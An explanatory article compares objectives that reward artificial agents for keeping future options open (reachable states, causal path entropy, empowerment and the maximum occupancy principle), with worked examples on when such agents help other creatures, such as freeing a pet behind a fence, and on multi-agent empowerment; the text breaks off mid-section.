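# Objectives that maximise future options, and whether they make agents help others

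## How an agent's future options are measured

An option-maximising objective rewards an artificial agent only for the number, variety or controllability of its possible futures. The agent is given no other task, such as winning a game or fetching a parcel. Physicists, computer scientists and neuroscientists have proposed several such objectives since 2005, partly to explain why animals behave sensibly when they have nothing in particular to do, and partly to build machines that need no hand-written goal.

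Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, just as they would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. They can choose without working through every course their lives could take, because they can see that one situation leaves them more options than the other.

Most environments contain other agents, whose actions widen or narrow an agent's options. If an agent aims only to keep its own future options open, whether it helps, ignores or restricts the others depends a good deal on how those options are measured. Four measures are in use: a count of reachable states, causal path entropy, empowerment, and the discounted entropy of the maximum occupancy principle. They can agree on a simple one-step choice, such as a junction where each of four reliable doors leads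 to a different room. They differ when outcomes depend on chance, when several actions have the same result, or when the agent looks further ahead.

### States, policies and horizons

An agent, such as an animal, a robot or a dot in a simulation, senses its surroundings and acts on them. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Many of these experiments take place in a grid world, a board of cells, where a state might list the agent's cell, its remaining energy and the position of anything else that moves. Each action takes the world from one state to the next, with certainty or by chance, and $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state, so a policy can be deliberately random.

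The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which an objective measures options. Some objectives count only the next $n$ steps, while others use discounting, which weights whatever happens $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the effective horizon is roughly 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$ and roughly two when $\gamma = 0.5$.

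### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Three of the four measures come from information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and $k$ equally likely outcomes have $\log_2 k$ bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once someone knows $X$.

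Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $X$ is an action and $Y$ its outcome, $H(Y)$ is the variety of outcomes and $H(Y|X)$ is the part of that variety the action does not control. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) likewise interprets the difference as the variety that remains controllable.

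Mutual information depends on how someone happens to use a channel. A telephone line carries no information while the caller repeats one word. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best possible use:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the signal sent and $Y$ the signal received. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calculates the capacity from action to sensation for a site in a lattice of spins, each pointing up or down. The site can flip or stay as it is, and it senses how its neighbours are aligned relative to itself. When more neighbours point one way than the other, flipping reverses what the site senses, so the capacity is 1 bit. When equal numbers point each way, the site senses the same thing whatever it does, so the capacity is 0.

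### Counting reachable states

The simplest measure counts the states that the agent can get to within $n$ steps:

$$N_n(s) = \left|\{s' : s' \text{ is reachable from } s \text{ within } n \text{ steps}\}\right|$$

Taking $\log_2 N_n(s)$ puts the count on the same scale as the other measures. Board-game players have long used a similar count. In Othello, a player's mobility is the number of moves available to them, and preferring positions with higher mobility was a breakthrough in the game's strategy.

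The count treats a cell that the agent can enter at will the same as one it might reach by accident once in a million tries. When chance plays a part, a measure therefore needs probabilities. It can use them in two quite different ways, to measure how varied the futures are or how far the agent can choose among them.

### Causal path entropy

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, took variety as their measure. They wanted a physical account of intelligence, simple enough to write down as a force. Physicists already knew entropic forces, which push a system towards the kinds of configuration that it can realise in the most ways. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present configurations with whole futures. For a system now in state $x(0)$, they considered every path $x(t)$ that it might take over the next $\tau$ units of time, and defined the causal path entropy of the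 present state $X$ as

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)|x(0)) \ln \Pr(x(t)|x(0))\, \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

The integral adds up contributions from all possible paths, and $k_B$, Boltzmann's constant, only sets the units. The force then points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c \nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

$X_0$ is the present state, and $T_c$, a "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force. The formula contains no policy. Random disturbances from the environment generate the paths. If the system and environment are both deterministic, there is only one path, so the force is zero.

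In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. A disc representing an animal was too large to enter a tube, but it freed a disc inside by knocking a smaller disc into the tube, which they compare to tool use. Two other discs, each with its own force, worked together to pull on a string. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and $\tau$ was longer than the system's natural timescale (for the pole, the time it needs to swing through a semicircle). They also suggest that such agents are "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for food, which seems somewhat at odds with the cooperation between the two discs pulling the string.

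Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the published formula produces no force in the simulated systems. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. In these systems, each step adds Gaussian noise, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on how wide it is. If the noise is equally wide everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy, so the slope is zero and there is no force. The walls of the box do not change this, because the simulated particles bounce off them elastically, and a bounced path is the mirror image of a path that never hit the wall. Kappen allows that the argument might not apply to the tool and string puzzles if some variables are hidden, but holds that it does apply to the particle and the pole. If he is right, the formula does not explain why the particle moved to the centre, and the simulations are weak evidence for the theory behind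 them. Researchers still use the measure. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes it as the diversity of an agent's future options and has agents navigate by climbing its slope.

### Empowerment

In 2005, eight years before that work, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure based on control in *Empowerment*. They were addressing a biological problem. An animal must choose well today, but evolution provides feedback mostly through death, and that feedback is slow and sparse. They conjectured that organisms might have a general-purpose guide that uses only local knowledge and takes the same form for every species. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and in each case the agent gains options.

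To compute empowerment, suppose that the agent may choose any sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n = (A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$. Its sensor then registers something, $S_{t+n}$. Treat the actions as a signal sent and the sensor reading as a signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent could write into the world through its actions and read back through its senses. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses.

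In a deterministic world, the agent's actions fully determine the reading, so $H(S_{t+n}|A^n) = 0$, and the best the agent can do is spread its choices so that every reachable reading is equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable readings. Maximising it therefore leads an agent to wherever it can reach the most future states, as Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*.

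The word "could" in the definition matters. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, liken the calculation to taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body. Empowerment scores what that body could do, so an agent can have high empowerment and sit still. Later authors have changed this in both directions: effective empowerment uses the policy that the agent actually follows, and a measure called choice estimates the variety of states that another agent reaches by watching it. (POWER, due to Turner and colleagues, asks instead how much a state is worth on average to an optimal agent with any of many possible goals.)

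Empowerment depends just as much on the choice of sensor, which determines which outcomes count as different. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are one option if the sensor registers only which page is open, but two if it also registers which hand was used. If the sensor includes another agent's position, the ability to push that agent from place to place counts as empowerment like any other control.

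In a uniform world, an agent's empowerment grows slowly as it looks further ahead. On an open board where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. Its empowerment is 2.3 bits at one step, 5.9 at five and 7.8 at ten. Path entropy grows much faster, by 2.3 bits with every step if the agent moves at random, because it counts routes, and there are far more routes than destinations. Empowerment rises more when a longer horizon brings something new within reach. Klyubin and his co-authors describe a jump when the horizon becomes long enough to include an object that the agent can manipulate.

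### The maximum occupancy principle

The most recent of the four measures comes from neuroscience. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, wanted to explain why animals are so restless, and why they vary what they do even when one way of doing it works. The usual theory holds that animals explore in order to find rewards. The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) turns this around: food is a means to go on moving, and an agent tries to pass through as many different sequences of actions and states as it can. At step $t$ the agent earns

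$$r_t = \alpha H(A_t|s_t) + \beta H(S'|s_t,a_t)$$

where $S'$ is the next state. Under policy $\pi$, a state is worth the discounted total that the agent can expect to earn from there on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

The first entropy is the unpredictability of the agent's own action. The second is the unpredictability of what happens after it acts, and the weights $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \geq 0$ set how much each counts. The paper justifies using entropy by requiring that a rarer transition have a larger gain, that the gain vary smoothly with probability, and that the occupancy of a two-step path be the sum over its steps. The only gain that meets these requirements for a transition of probability $p$ is $-k\ln p$, with $k$ positive, and its average is entropy.

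Because the measure adds up over time, it has a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it. For the best policy the equation is

$$V^*(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\beta H(S'|s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)V^*(s')\right)\right]$$

and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's term in the sum. More available actions mean more terms, and so a higher value. Actions that lead to states with rich futures have larger terms, so the agent takes them more often, though it never quite rules out the rest. A computer solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again; the paper proves that this always converges to the same answer.

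The mutual information of a whole path is not the sum of the mutual information of its steps, so a program has to calculate empowerment separately for each state, over every sequence of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences at a five-step horizon and almost ten million at ten steps.

Kappen's objection does not defeat MOP, because the available action entropy differs from state to state. An agent next to a wall has fewer moves, and a dead agent has only one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues in effect tested this by replacing the action entropy with a relative version, which scores the agent only on how close it comes to choosing evenly among its available actions. All states then became equally good, and the agent wandered at random and soon died.

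### Four doors and a random room

An agent at a junction with four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room, can reach four states, so the count gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If it picks a door at random, its one-step path has an entropy of 2 bits. Its empowerment is also 2 bits, because the outcomes have 2 bits of entropy and the door it picks determines which one occurs. MOP gives 2 bits of action entropy and no state entropy.

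Now suppose the agent is in a room with four buttons, and pressing any of them moves it at random to one of four equally likely cells. The entropy of the next state, $H(S')$, is still 2 bits. But the choice of button doesn't change the probability of reaching each cell, so $H(S'|A)$ is also 2 bits and empowerment is 0.

The table adds a third case, in which eight reliable doors lead to the same four rooms, two doors to each room. All values are in bits and cover a single step, assuming the futures after it are equally good.

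| Measure | Four reliable doors | Random room, four buttons | Eight doors, four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of reachable states | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy of the state path, random choice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MOP, actions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MOP, actions and states (α = β = 1) | 2 | 4 | 3 |

MOP with equal weights scores the random room twice as high as the junction. Even with $\beta = 0$, the useless buttons get the maximum score, because MOP measures the variety of the agent's actions, whether or not they have any effect. It also gives a higher score for duplicate doors, which empowerment counts as one.

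Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative $\beta$ makes MOP approximate empowerment. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, the junction scores 2 and the random room scores 0, the same as their empowerment values, but the duplicate doors still score 3.

Most real situations lie between the junction and the random room. Suppose that each of the four doors works half the time and otherwise sends the agent to one of the four rooms at random. The agent then reaches the room it intended with probability 0.625, and its empowerment is 0.45 bits. The unreliable doors reduce its empowerment by more than three quarters, even though it can still reach the same number of rooms.

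### Why these agents avoid death

Agents that follow these formulas eat, flee and keep their balance, although none of the formulas includes a term for survival. They do so because the simulations represent death as an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave and where its only action is to stay. Once the agent is dead, both entropies in the MOP formula stay at zero, so the state has a value of zero.

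The agent's strong tendency to avoid death comes almost entirely from looking far ahead. Let an agent have nine harmless actions in every living state, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Each step alive adds $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 nats, so a living state has a value of $2.2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 220 nats when $\gamma = 0.99$. If one further action were fatal, the policy formula would make each safe action about $e^{217}$ times as likely as the fatal one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, each safe action would be only nine times as likely.

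This also explains why MOP agents can look purposeful. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) gave an agent an energy store of 30 units. Above about 15 units, the agent varied its actions widely and roamed between two food sources. Below that, it headed for food with little variation, because it was close enough to starving to risk losing all its later roaming.

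Empowerment leads to much the same behaviour. Salge and colleagues equate death with zero empowerment, when an agent can no longer affect anything it senses. But the agent avoids death only when it falls within the horizon. With a five-step horizon, starvation does not affect the score until it is about five steps away, which may be too late if the food is further away than that.

Kiefer doubts that MOP's survival instinct is as natural as it looks. A dead body decays and disperses, which raises its physical entropy. An agent that sought entropy should therefore find death attractive, unless its designer has already separated the agent from the world and decided that losing all actions counts as zero. Kiefer is right that the survival instinct depends on a modelling choice as well as on the principle. The objection applies less to empowerment. A body can decay in countless ways, but if the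 agent's actions don't influence which one happens, the mutual information is still zero. The negative-$\beta$ version of MOP has a different weakness. An agent with few actions in a very noisy place can score below zero while alive, so death, which scores exactly zero, would be an improvement.

In every version, the agent's own death scores zero. Another agent's death affects the sum only if it changes what may happen to the first agent or what the first agent can do.

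### Control and variety compared

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether MOP agents get stuck where outcomes are random. They made one room of a four-room grid world noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its action. The larger $\beta$ was, the more the room attracted the agent. A larger $\gamma$ reduced the time it spent there, because it could not control its moves in the room and so could not reliably reach food. In a second experiment, a cart balanced a pole on a track where pushes sometimes had no effect on the right half. Agents with $\beta = 0$ spent less time on that side the more often pushes failed, while agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time there, which sometimes noticeably reduced their life expectancy.

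An empowerment agent does not seek noise in this way, because outcomes it does not control add nothing to its score and usually lower it. A neighbour whose movements nobody can predict is therefore only noise to an empowerment agent, but counts as variety for a MOP agent with positive $\beta$ if the neighbour's position is part of the state.

The same paper compares the two objectives in versions of both worlds without noise. The grid world had four rooms of five by five cells, with food in a corner of each room, and each agent lost one unit of energy per step. The MOP agent, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, travelled through all four rooms. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment. It settled in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, went to the food when its energy ran low, and kept alternating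 between the two indefinitely.

An episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit either end of the track. The MOP cart ranged widely along the track and kept swinging the pole, which the paper calls dancing. The empowerment cart held the pole close to upright. This position gives the most control because an upright pole is unstable, so small pushes lead to very different outcomes. The empowerment cart behaved slightly randomly only because the program approximated its score, and a better approximation would have made it even more predictable.

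Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that MOP produces much more variable behaviour, and that empowerment agents tend to find a position of high control and stay near it. The observation is sound, but the set-up explains part of the difference. MOP rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. The empowerment agent was greedy and chose randomly only to break ties, and its score did not reward it for using its options. The agents' horizons also differed. In the grid world, the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, while MOP's discount factor of 0.99 gave it an effective horizon of roughly a hundred steps. The gap was much smaller on the track, where the empowerment cart looked thirty time steps ahead, in three pushes of ten, and MOP's effective horizon was about fifty. The dancing on the track is therefore better evidence that the objectives themselves differ. Kiefer adds that these experiments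 mostly set $\beta = 0$, so they tested the pursuit of varied actions and provide little evidence about the pursuit of varied states.

The newer experiment by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote has the same problem. They used a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners that filled and emptied at random, and the agent had to visit a source to see whether it held food. The MOP agent kept travelling between the two corners, while the empowerment agent stayed near one of them. But the corners are eight moves apart and the empowerment agent looked only five moves ahead, so when it was at one corner, the other was beyond its horizon. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge this and explain that a ten-step horizon would have required far more computation than the other methods. Moreno-Bote also co-wrote the original MOP paper, so a comparison with matched horizons by someone with no stake in either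 theory would be stronger evidence.

### Prosocial, cooperative and altruistic behaviour

Words for helping imply a motive, but an agent that maximises its own options can help others without caring about them. Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, whatever its motive. In work on option-maximising agents, the benefit is usually that the other agent has more options, which may not be what that agent wants. Behaviour is cooperative when two or more agents coordinate their actions and each gains by its own measure, and altruistic when the helper gives up something by its own measure.

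Suppose one agent opens a gate and a second agent walks through. If the open gate also gives the first agent somewhere new to go, it has acted prosocially at no loss to itself. If the gate is too heavy for either to move alone and they push it together because both want to get out, they cooperate. If the first agent has to stay in place to hold the gate open while the second leaves, and the first agent's score falls as a result, the act is altruistic.

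In this sense, the two discs that pull a string in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation cooperate, but neither is altruistic. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use "altruistic" more loosely, for an agent that leaves a fence open for a pet and has less variety in its own actions as a result. But the pet's movements count towards the agent's score, and the open fence raises that score.

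## When another's freedom is counted in the agent's own future

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their agent a pet to show that helping can come from an objective with no term for anyone's welfare. In their abstract, they list "a basic form of altruistic behavior" among the things that follow from maximising path entropy. The experiment is small enough to check by hand, and the arithmetic shows how much the agent gains by freeing the pet and how little it gives up.

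### The pet and the fence

The arena is a five-by-five grid. A fence can block the middle column, which leaves two columns on each side. The agent can walk through the fence even when it is closed, but the pet cannot. A lever opens and closes the fence, and the agent has to stand in the bottom left corner to use it.

At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell, diagonals included, or stays put. At the lever it has one extra action, which opens or closes the fence. The pet has the same moves but picks among them uniformly at random. It starts in the lower right corner, and the agent starts in the middle of the second column, on the lever's side. A state consists of the agent's cell, the pet's cell and whether the fence is open, which makes 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 states. There is no food and no death, so the survival instinct seen in other MOP experiments plays no part.

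Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept the action weight $\alpha$ at 1 and raised the state weight $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 70 runs of 2,000 steps at each value. At $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet stayed mostly on the right, where it had started. The fence was open more often as $\beta$ rose. At $\beta = 1$, it was open nearly all the time, and the pet wandered over the whole board.

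The figure of one half at $\beta = 0$ reflects the agent's indifference to whether the fence is open or closed. The agent scores only for variety in its own actions, the fence never blocks it, and the lever offers one extra action in either case. So the agent occasionally pulls the lever for variety and leaves the fence in whatever position results. An agent wandering at random would pull it only about once in 170 steps, so a pet on the wrong side of a closed fence could be stuck for a long time.

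### Why an open fence pays

The $\beta$ term in the MOP score rewards whatever uncertainty about the next state remains once the agent has acted. Here the action settles the agent's next cell and the position of the fence, so the only uncertainty left is where the pet will go. If the pet has $m$ equally likely moves, then

$$H(S'|s,a) = \ln m$$

A pet with only two possible moves adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, and a pet with nine adds $\ln 9 = 2.20$. Going from two moves to nine therefore adds $1.50\beta$ nats per step to the agent's score.

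The gain on the actual board is smaller, because even behind the closed fence the pet has four or six moves from every cell. On the open board it has four in a corner, six at an edge and nine elsewhere. Weighting each cell by how often a random walker is there gives an average of 1.67 nats per step behind the fence and 1.95 on the open board, so freeing the pet gains the agent $0.28\beta$ nats per step. The figures in this part follow from the published set-up, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do not report them.

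The agent loses some action entropy because it uses the lever less. In the lever's corner it has four ordinary moves, and using the lever is a fifth action, which raises the highest possible action entropy from $\ln 4 = 1.39$ to $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats. If it never uses the lever again, it loses 0.22 nats for each step it spends in that corner. An agent moving at random is there about 3% of the time, so the loss averages less than 0.007 nats per step. An agent that looks ahead loses even less because it avoids corners, where it has few moves. At $\beta = 1$ the gain is at least forty times the loss.

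The agent also gives up some action entropy to reach the lever. The corner is two moves from its starting cell, and by going straight there and pulling the lever it forgoes at most 6.0 nats. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used in several of the paper's other experiments, an open fence is worth about 28 nats in total at $\beta = 1$, far more than the agent gives up. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is worth only 2.8 nats. The agent then has some reason to leave the fence open when it happens to pass the lever, but not to hurry there, which fits the gradual rise in the results. A short-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would gain just 0.56 nats even at $\beta = 1$, so it would not make a special trip to the lever.

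The agent in the experiment helps the pet partly because the pen is small. The agent's gain does not grow with the territory it opens up, because MOP adds up the unpredictability of single steps, and a pet in the middle of a large pen steps just as unpredictably as a pet on an open plain. On a board of 101 by 101 cells with the same fence down the middle, opening the fence would give the pet more than 5,000 extra cells but gain the agent only $0.006\beta$ nats per step, because the pet would rarely be close enough to the fence for it to restrict the pet's moves. At $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 0.6 nats, less than the agent forgoes by taking a single predetermined step in open space.

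### A predictable pet

The published runs vary only $\beta$, so we can only infer from the formula how the agent would act with a different pet or no pet.

Suppose the pet walks a fixed circuit, a long one when the fence is open and a short one when it is closed. Its next cell is certain either way, so the entropy of that cell is $\ln 1 = 0$. The agent therefore gains nothing by opening the fence at any value of $\beta$, and leaves it open about half the time, as it did at $\beta = 0$.

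The agent has less reason to free a pet that has a goal. Suppose there is a food bowl on the left of the board. While the fence is closed, the pet paces at random, which adds an average of $1.67\beta$ nats per step to the agent's score. Once free, it heads for the bowl, taking the best of nine moves 90% of the time and one of the other eight at random otherwise, which adds only $0.53\beta$ nats per step. Opening the fence therefore lowers the agent's score by about $1.1\beta$ nats per step while the pet is on its way, so a higher $\beta$ gives the agent more reason to keep the fence closed. The pet in the experiment moves at random and has no aims, which is the case where freeing the pet best matches raising the agent's score.

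How predictable the pet is also depends on what the agent knows. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remark, about a noisy region in another experiment, that the randomness might be real or might reflect the agent's own uncertainty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote have since extended MOP to worlds with hidden features. Their agent has a belief, which is a set of probabilities for whatever it cannot see, and the $\beta$ term measures the joint entropy of the next visible state and the next belief. In this version, a pet with a hidden destination would look random at first. As the agent learned the pet's habits, the pet would become more predictable and the agent would have less reason to keep the fence open. Their simulations had $\beta = 0$ and no second creature, so they do not test this.

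### A random machine

The pet could be replaced with a light that jumps from cell to cell at random, with the lever controlling whether the light can cross the middle column. The equations contain only states, actions and probabilities, so if the light has the same probabilities as the pet, the optimal policy is the same and the agent would free the light as readily as the pet.

A machine that tosses a fair coin at every step adds 0.69 nats per step if the state includes the result, more than twice what the pet's freedom adds on this board. If the agent could either start the machine or open the fence, but not both, it would start the machine and leave the pet shut in.

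Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*. In their "grand roulette", a gambler who follows MOP finds a wheel with a vast number of possible bets and plays it forever. They present this as a paradox of their own theory, alongside paradoxes for rival theories. They regard such cases as caricatures that still show how the theories differ. In a world with food, a far-sighted agent would at least leave the wheel to eat, much as a higher discount factor kept MOP agents out of the noisy room. The pet's arena has no food or danger, so nothing would draw the agent away from a machine.

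Experimental evidence also suggests that a positive $\beta$ attracts agents to noise when no other creature is present. Besides the noisy room and the unreliable cart track, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a plane where, in one half, noise made each of the robot's sensed coordinates slightly too high or too low with equal probability. With noise of 1%, robots with $\beta = 0$ had no clear preference between the halves, while robots with a positive $\beta$ preferred the noisy one. At 5% and 7%, robots with $\beta$ at or near zero avoided the noisy half, since the noise could make them fall, but a higher $\beta$ still drew them towards it. The entropy bonus was the same at every noise level because entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are, not on how far apart they are. By the same reasoning, an agent gets as large an entropy bonus from a pet that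 moves between nine neighbouring cells as from one that chooses among nine very different futures.

### What the state includes

The agent frees the pet only because the designer included the pet's location in the agent's state. Without it, the pet adds nothing to the agent's score, and the rest of the state, the agent's cell and the fence, changes deterministically with the agent's actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that $\beta$ has no effect on the optimal policy in a deterministic world. The fence would then be open about half the time at every value of $\beta$.

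Including another creature in an agent's state is not enough to make the agent helpful. In the same paper's experiment with a mouse and a cat, the mouse follows MOP with $\beta = 0$ and its state includes the cat's location. The mouse has a home that the cat cannot enter, but the only food is outside, beyond an obstacle. The cat moves at random with a strong bias towards the mouse and kills it if they meet. The mouse often teases the cat and then runs around the obstacle so that the cat follows, which leaves the food unguarded. It runs clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a comparison agent rewarded only for staying alive runs clockwise up to 90% of the time.

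The mouse takes account of the cat only because the cat affects what the mouse can do later. It manipulates the cat, and a far-sighted mouse would have good reason to pull a lever that shut the cat away for good. A positive $\beta$ would give the cat's wandering some value, but at most $2.20\beta$ nats per step, and less if the cat chases predictably. The pet gets better treatment than the cat would because it is harmless and moves randomly, and because $\beta$ is positive.

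### What a negative weight would do

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues and the 2026 review both treat a negative state weight as an approximation to empowerment, but neither applies it to the pet. With $\beta = -1$, the agent's score falls by one nat for every nat that the pet's movements add. A free pet lowers the score by 0.28 nats per step on average, or by 1.50 in the example with two moves and nine. Changing only the sign of $\beta$ would therefore turn an agent that helps the pet into one that keeps the fence closed nearly all the time.

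It would be wrong to conclude that empowerment itself has this effect, because the approximation breaks down here. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, MOP scores a step as

$$H(A|s) - H(S'|s,A)$$

where the second term is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the action. The mutual information in the definition of empowerment can be written as

$$I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) - H(A|s,S')$$

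and its second term is the uncertainty about the action for someone who sees the outcome. In the pet's arena, anyone who sees the agent's new cell knows which move it made, however the pet has moved, so this term is zero. Take an agent in the middle of the board, choosing evenly among nine moves, with the pet right beside the fence and away from the top and bottom edges. The pet has six moves if the fence is closed and nine if it is open. MOP with $\beta = -1$ scores 0.41 nats with the fence closed and 0 with it open. One-step empowerment is 2.20 nats in both cases.

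An empowerment agent would therefore be indifferent to whether this pet is free, as long as the pet never gets in its way. If the pet could block the agent's path unpredictably, freeing the pet would lower the agent's empowerment. Over a horizon long enough to include the lever, the agent would also gain a little empowerment from being near the lever, because it could then influence where the pet will be. This gives the agent a reason to keep control of the fence, but no reason to prefer leaving it open.

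### Whether this is altruism

The word "altruistic" is easier to defend than these examples might suggest. The pet does end up with more freedom, and the agent's actions do become less varied. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put the word in quotation marks when they describe the result, and they claim only, in the heading of that passage, that MOP agents "can also seek entropy of others". In this arena, all the action entropy belongs to the agent and all the state entropy to the pet, so one can read $\beta$ as the weight the agent gives to the pet's freedom relative to its own. On that reading, the agent sacrifices some of its own freedom for the pet's. And people who open the gate because they enjoy watching their dog run still do the dog some good.

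But the separation is this clean only because the agent's own moves never go wrong on this board. In the noisy room, the same $\beta$ term rewarded the agent for being moved about at random. The formula does not distinguish the agent's accidents from the pet's choices, so an objective meant to favour others needs a separate term for their options. The agent's sacrifice is also very small, and its total score goes up, so its behaviour is prosocial rather than altruistic. This behaviour would stop if the pet became predictable or something noisier appeared.

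Later work on MOP has mostly studied single agents. In *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, agents are drawn to objects that they can play with or use as tools to reach more space, but the objects are not agents. In January 2026, Moreno-Bote and colleagues still listed large-scale models with several intrinsically motivated agents as an open question. A MOP agent varies its actions on purpose, so a companion with a positive $\beta$ might find it worth keeping free and alive as a lasting source of entropy. The nearest evidence comes from *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014), which used a model based on causal path entropy and found that agents can often keep more futures open by staying together as a group.

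## What happens when several agents each maximise their own options

Agents that each maximise their own options can get in each other's way, unlike the pet in the fence experiment, which had no objective of its own and could not get in the agent's way. For example, a driver who might turn either way at a junction has more options than one who can only go straight on, but the cars around that driver have fewer safe moves.

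### One agent's signal is another agent's noise

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as a signal to its own future sensor. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extend this to groups using the interference channel, a model from radio engineering. In this model, several transmitters each have their own receiver, but every receiver picks up all the transmissions. Similarly, each agent's future sensor receives that agent's signal along with noise from everyone else's actions.

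In the simplest case, two agents each take an action, $u_1$ or $u_2$, and each later reads a single number:

$$y_1 = u_1 + c\,u_2 + z_1 \qquad\qquad y_2 = u_2 + c\,u_1 + z_2$$

The coupling $c$ is the strength with which one agent's action affects the other's reading, and $z$ is sensor noise with variance $N$. Each agent also has a limited power $P$, the largest variance its actions may have, so it cannot push arbitrarily hard. If the actions and the noise are Gaussian, agent 1's empowerment is

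$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P_1}{N + c^2 P_2}\right)$$

Agent 1's empowerment falls as agent 2's power increases, unless $c$ is zero. This holds even if agent 2 never moves, because the formula depends on what agent 2 could do.

Pendulums and flocks don't obey such simple equations, so Shah and colleagues approximate. They work out where the system would drift if nobody acted, and then how a small change in agent $m$'s actions would alter agent $n$'s future state. They write this effect as a matrix, $F_{nm}$. If $C_n$ is agent $n$'s sensor and $S_m$ describes the spread of actions that agent $m$ might take, the total noise at agent $n$'s sensor is

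$$\Sigma_n = \Sigma_{\text{sensor}} + \sum_{m \neq n} C_n F_{nm} S_m F_{nm}^\top C_n^\top$$

and its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\left|C_n F_{nn} S_n F_{nn}^\top C_n^\top + \Sigma_n\right|}{\left|\Sigma_n\right|}$$

The bars denote determinants, which measure the spread of several readings at once, as variance does for one. The approximation is good for small pushes but less reliable for large ones.

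### Finding an equilibrium

An agent's best use of its power depends on how the others might use theirs. Shah and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Each agent's strategy is a probability distribution over the actions it might take.

They compute empowerment by iterative water-filling, a method from telecommunications. Suppose an agent can influence its sensor by two separate routes, one with noise of 1 and the other with noise of 4, and has 5 units of power to divide between them. It maximises its empowerment by distributing the power the way water fills a trough with an uneven floor. It puts 4 units into the quieter route and 1 into the noisier one, so that noise plus power equals 5 on each. With only 2 units, it would put both into the quieter route.

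With several agents, the calculation goes round the group:

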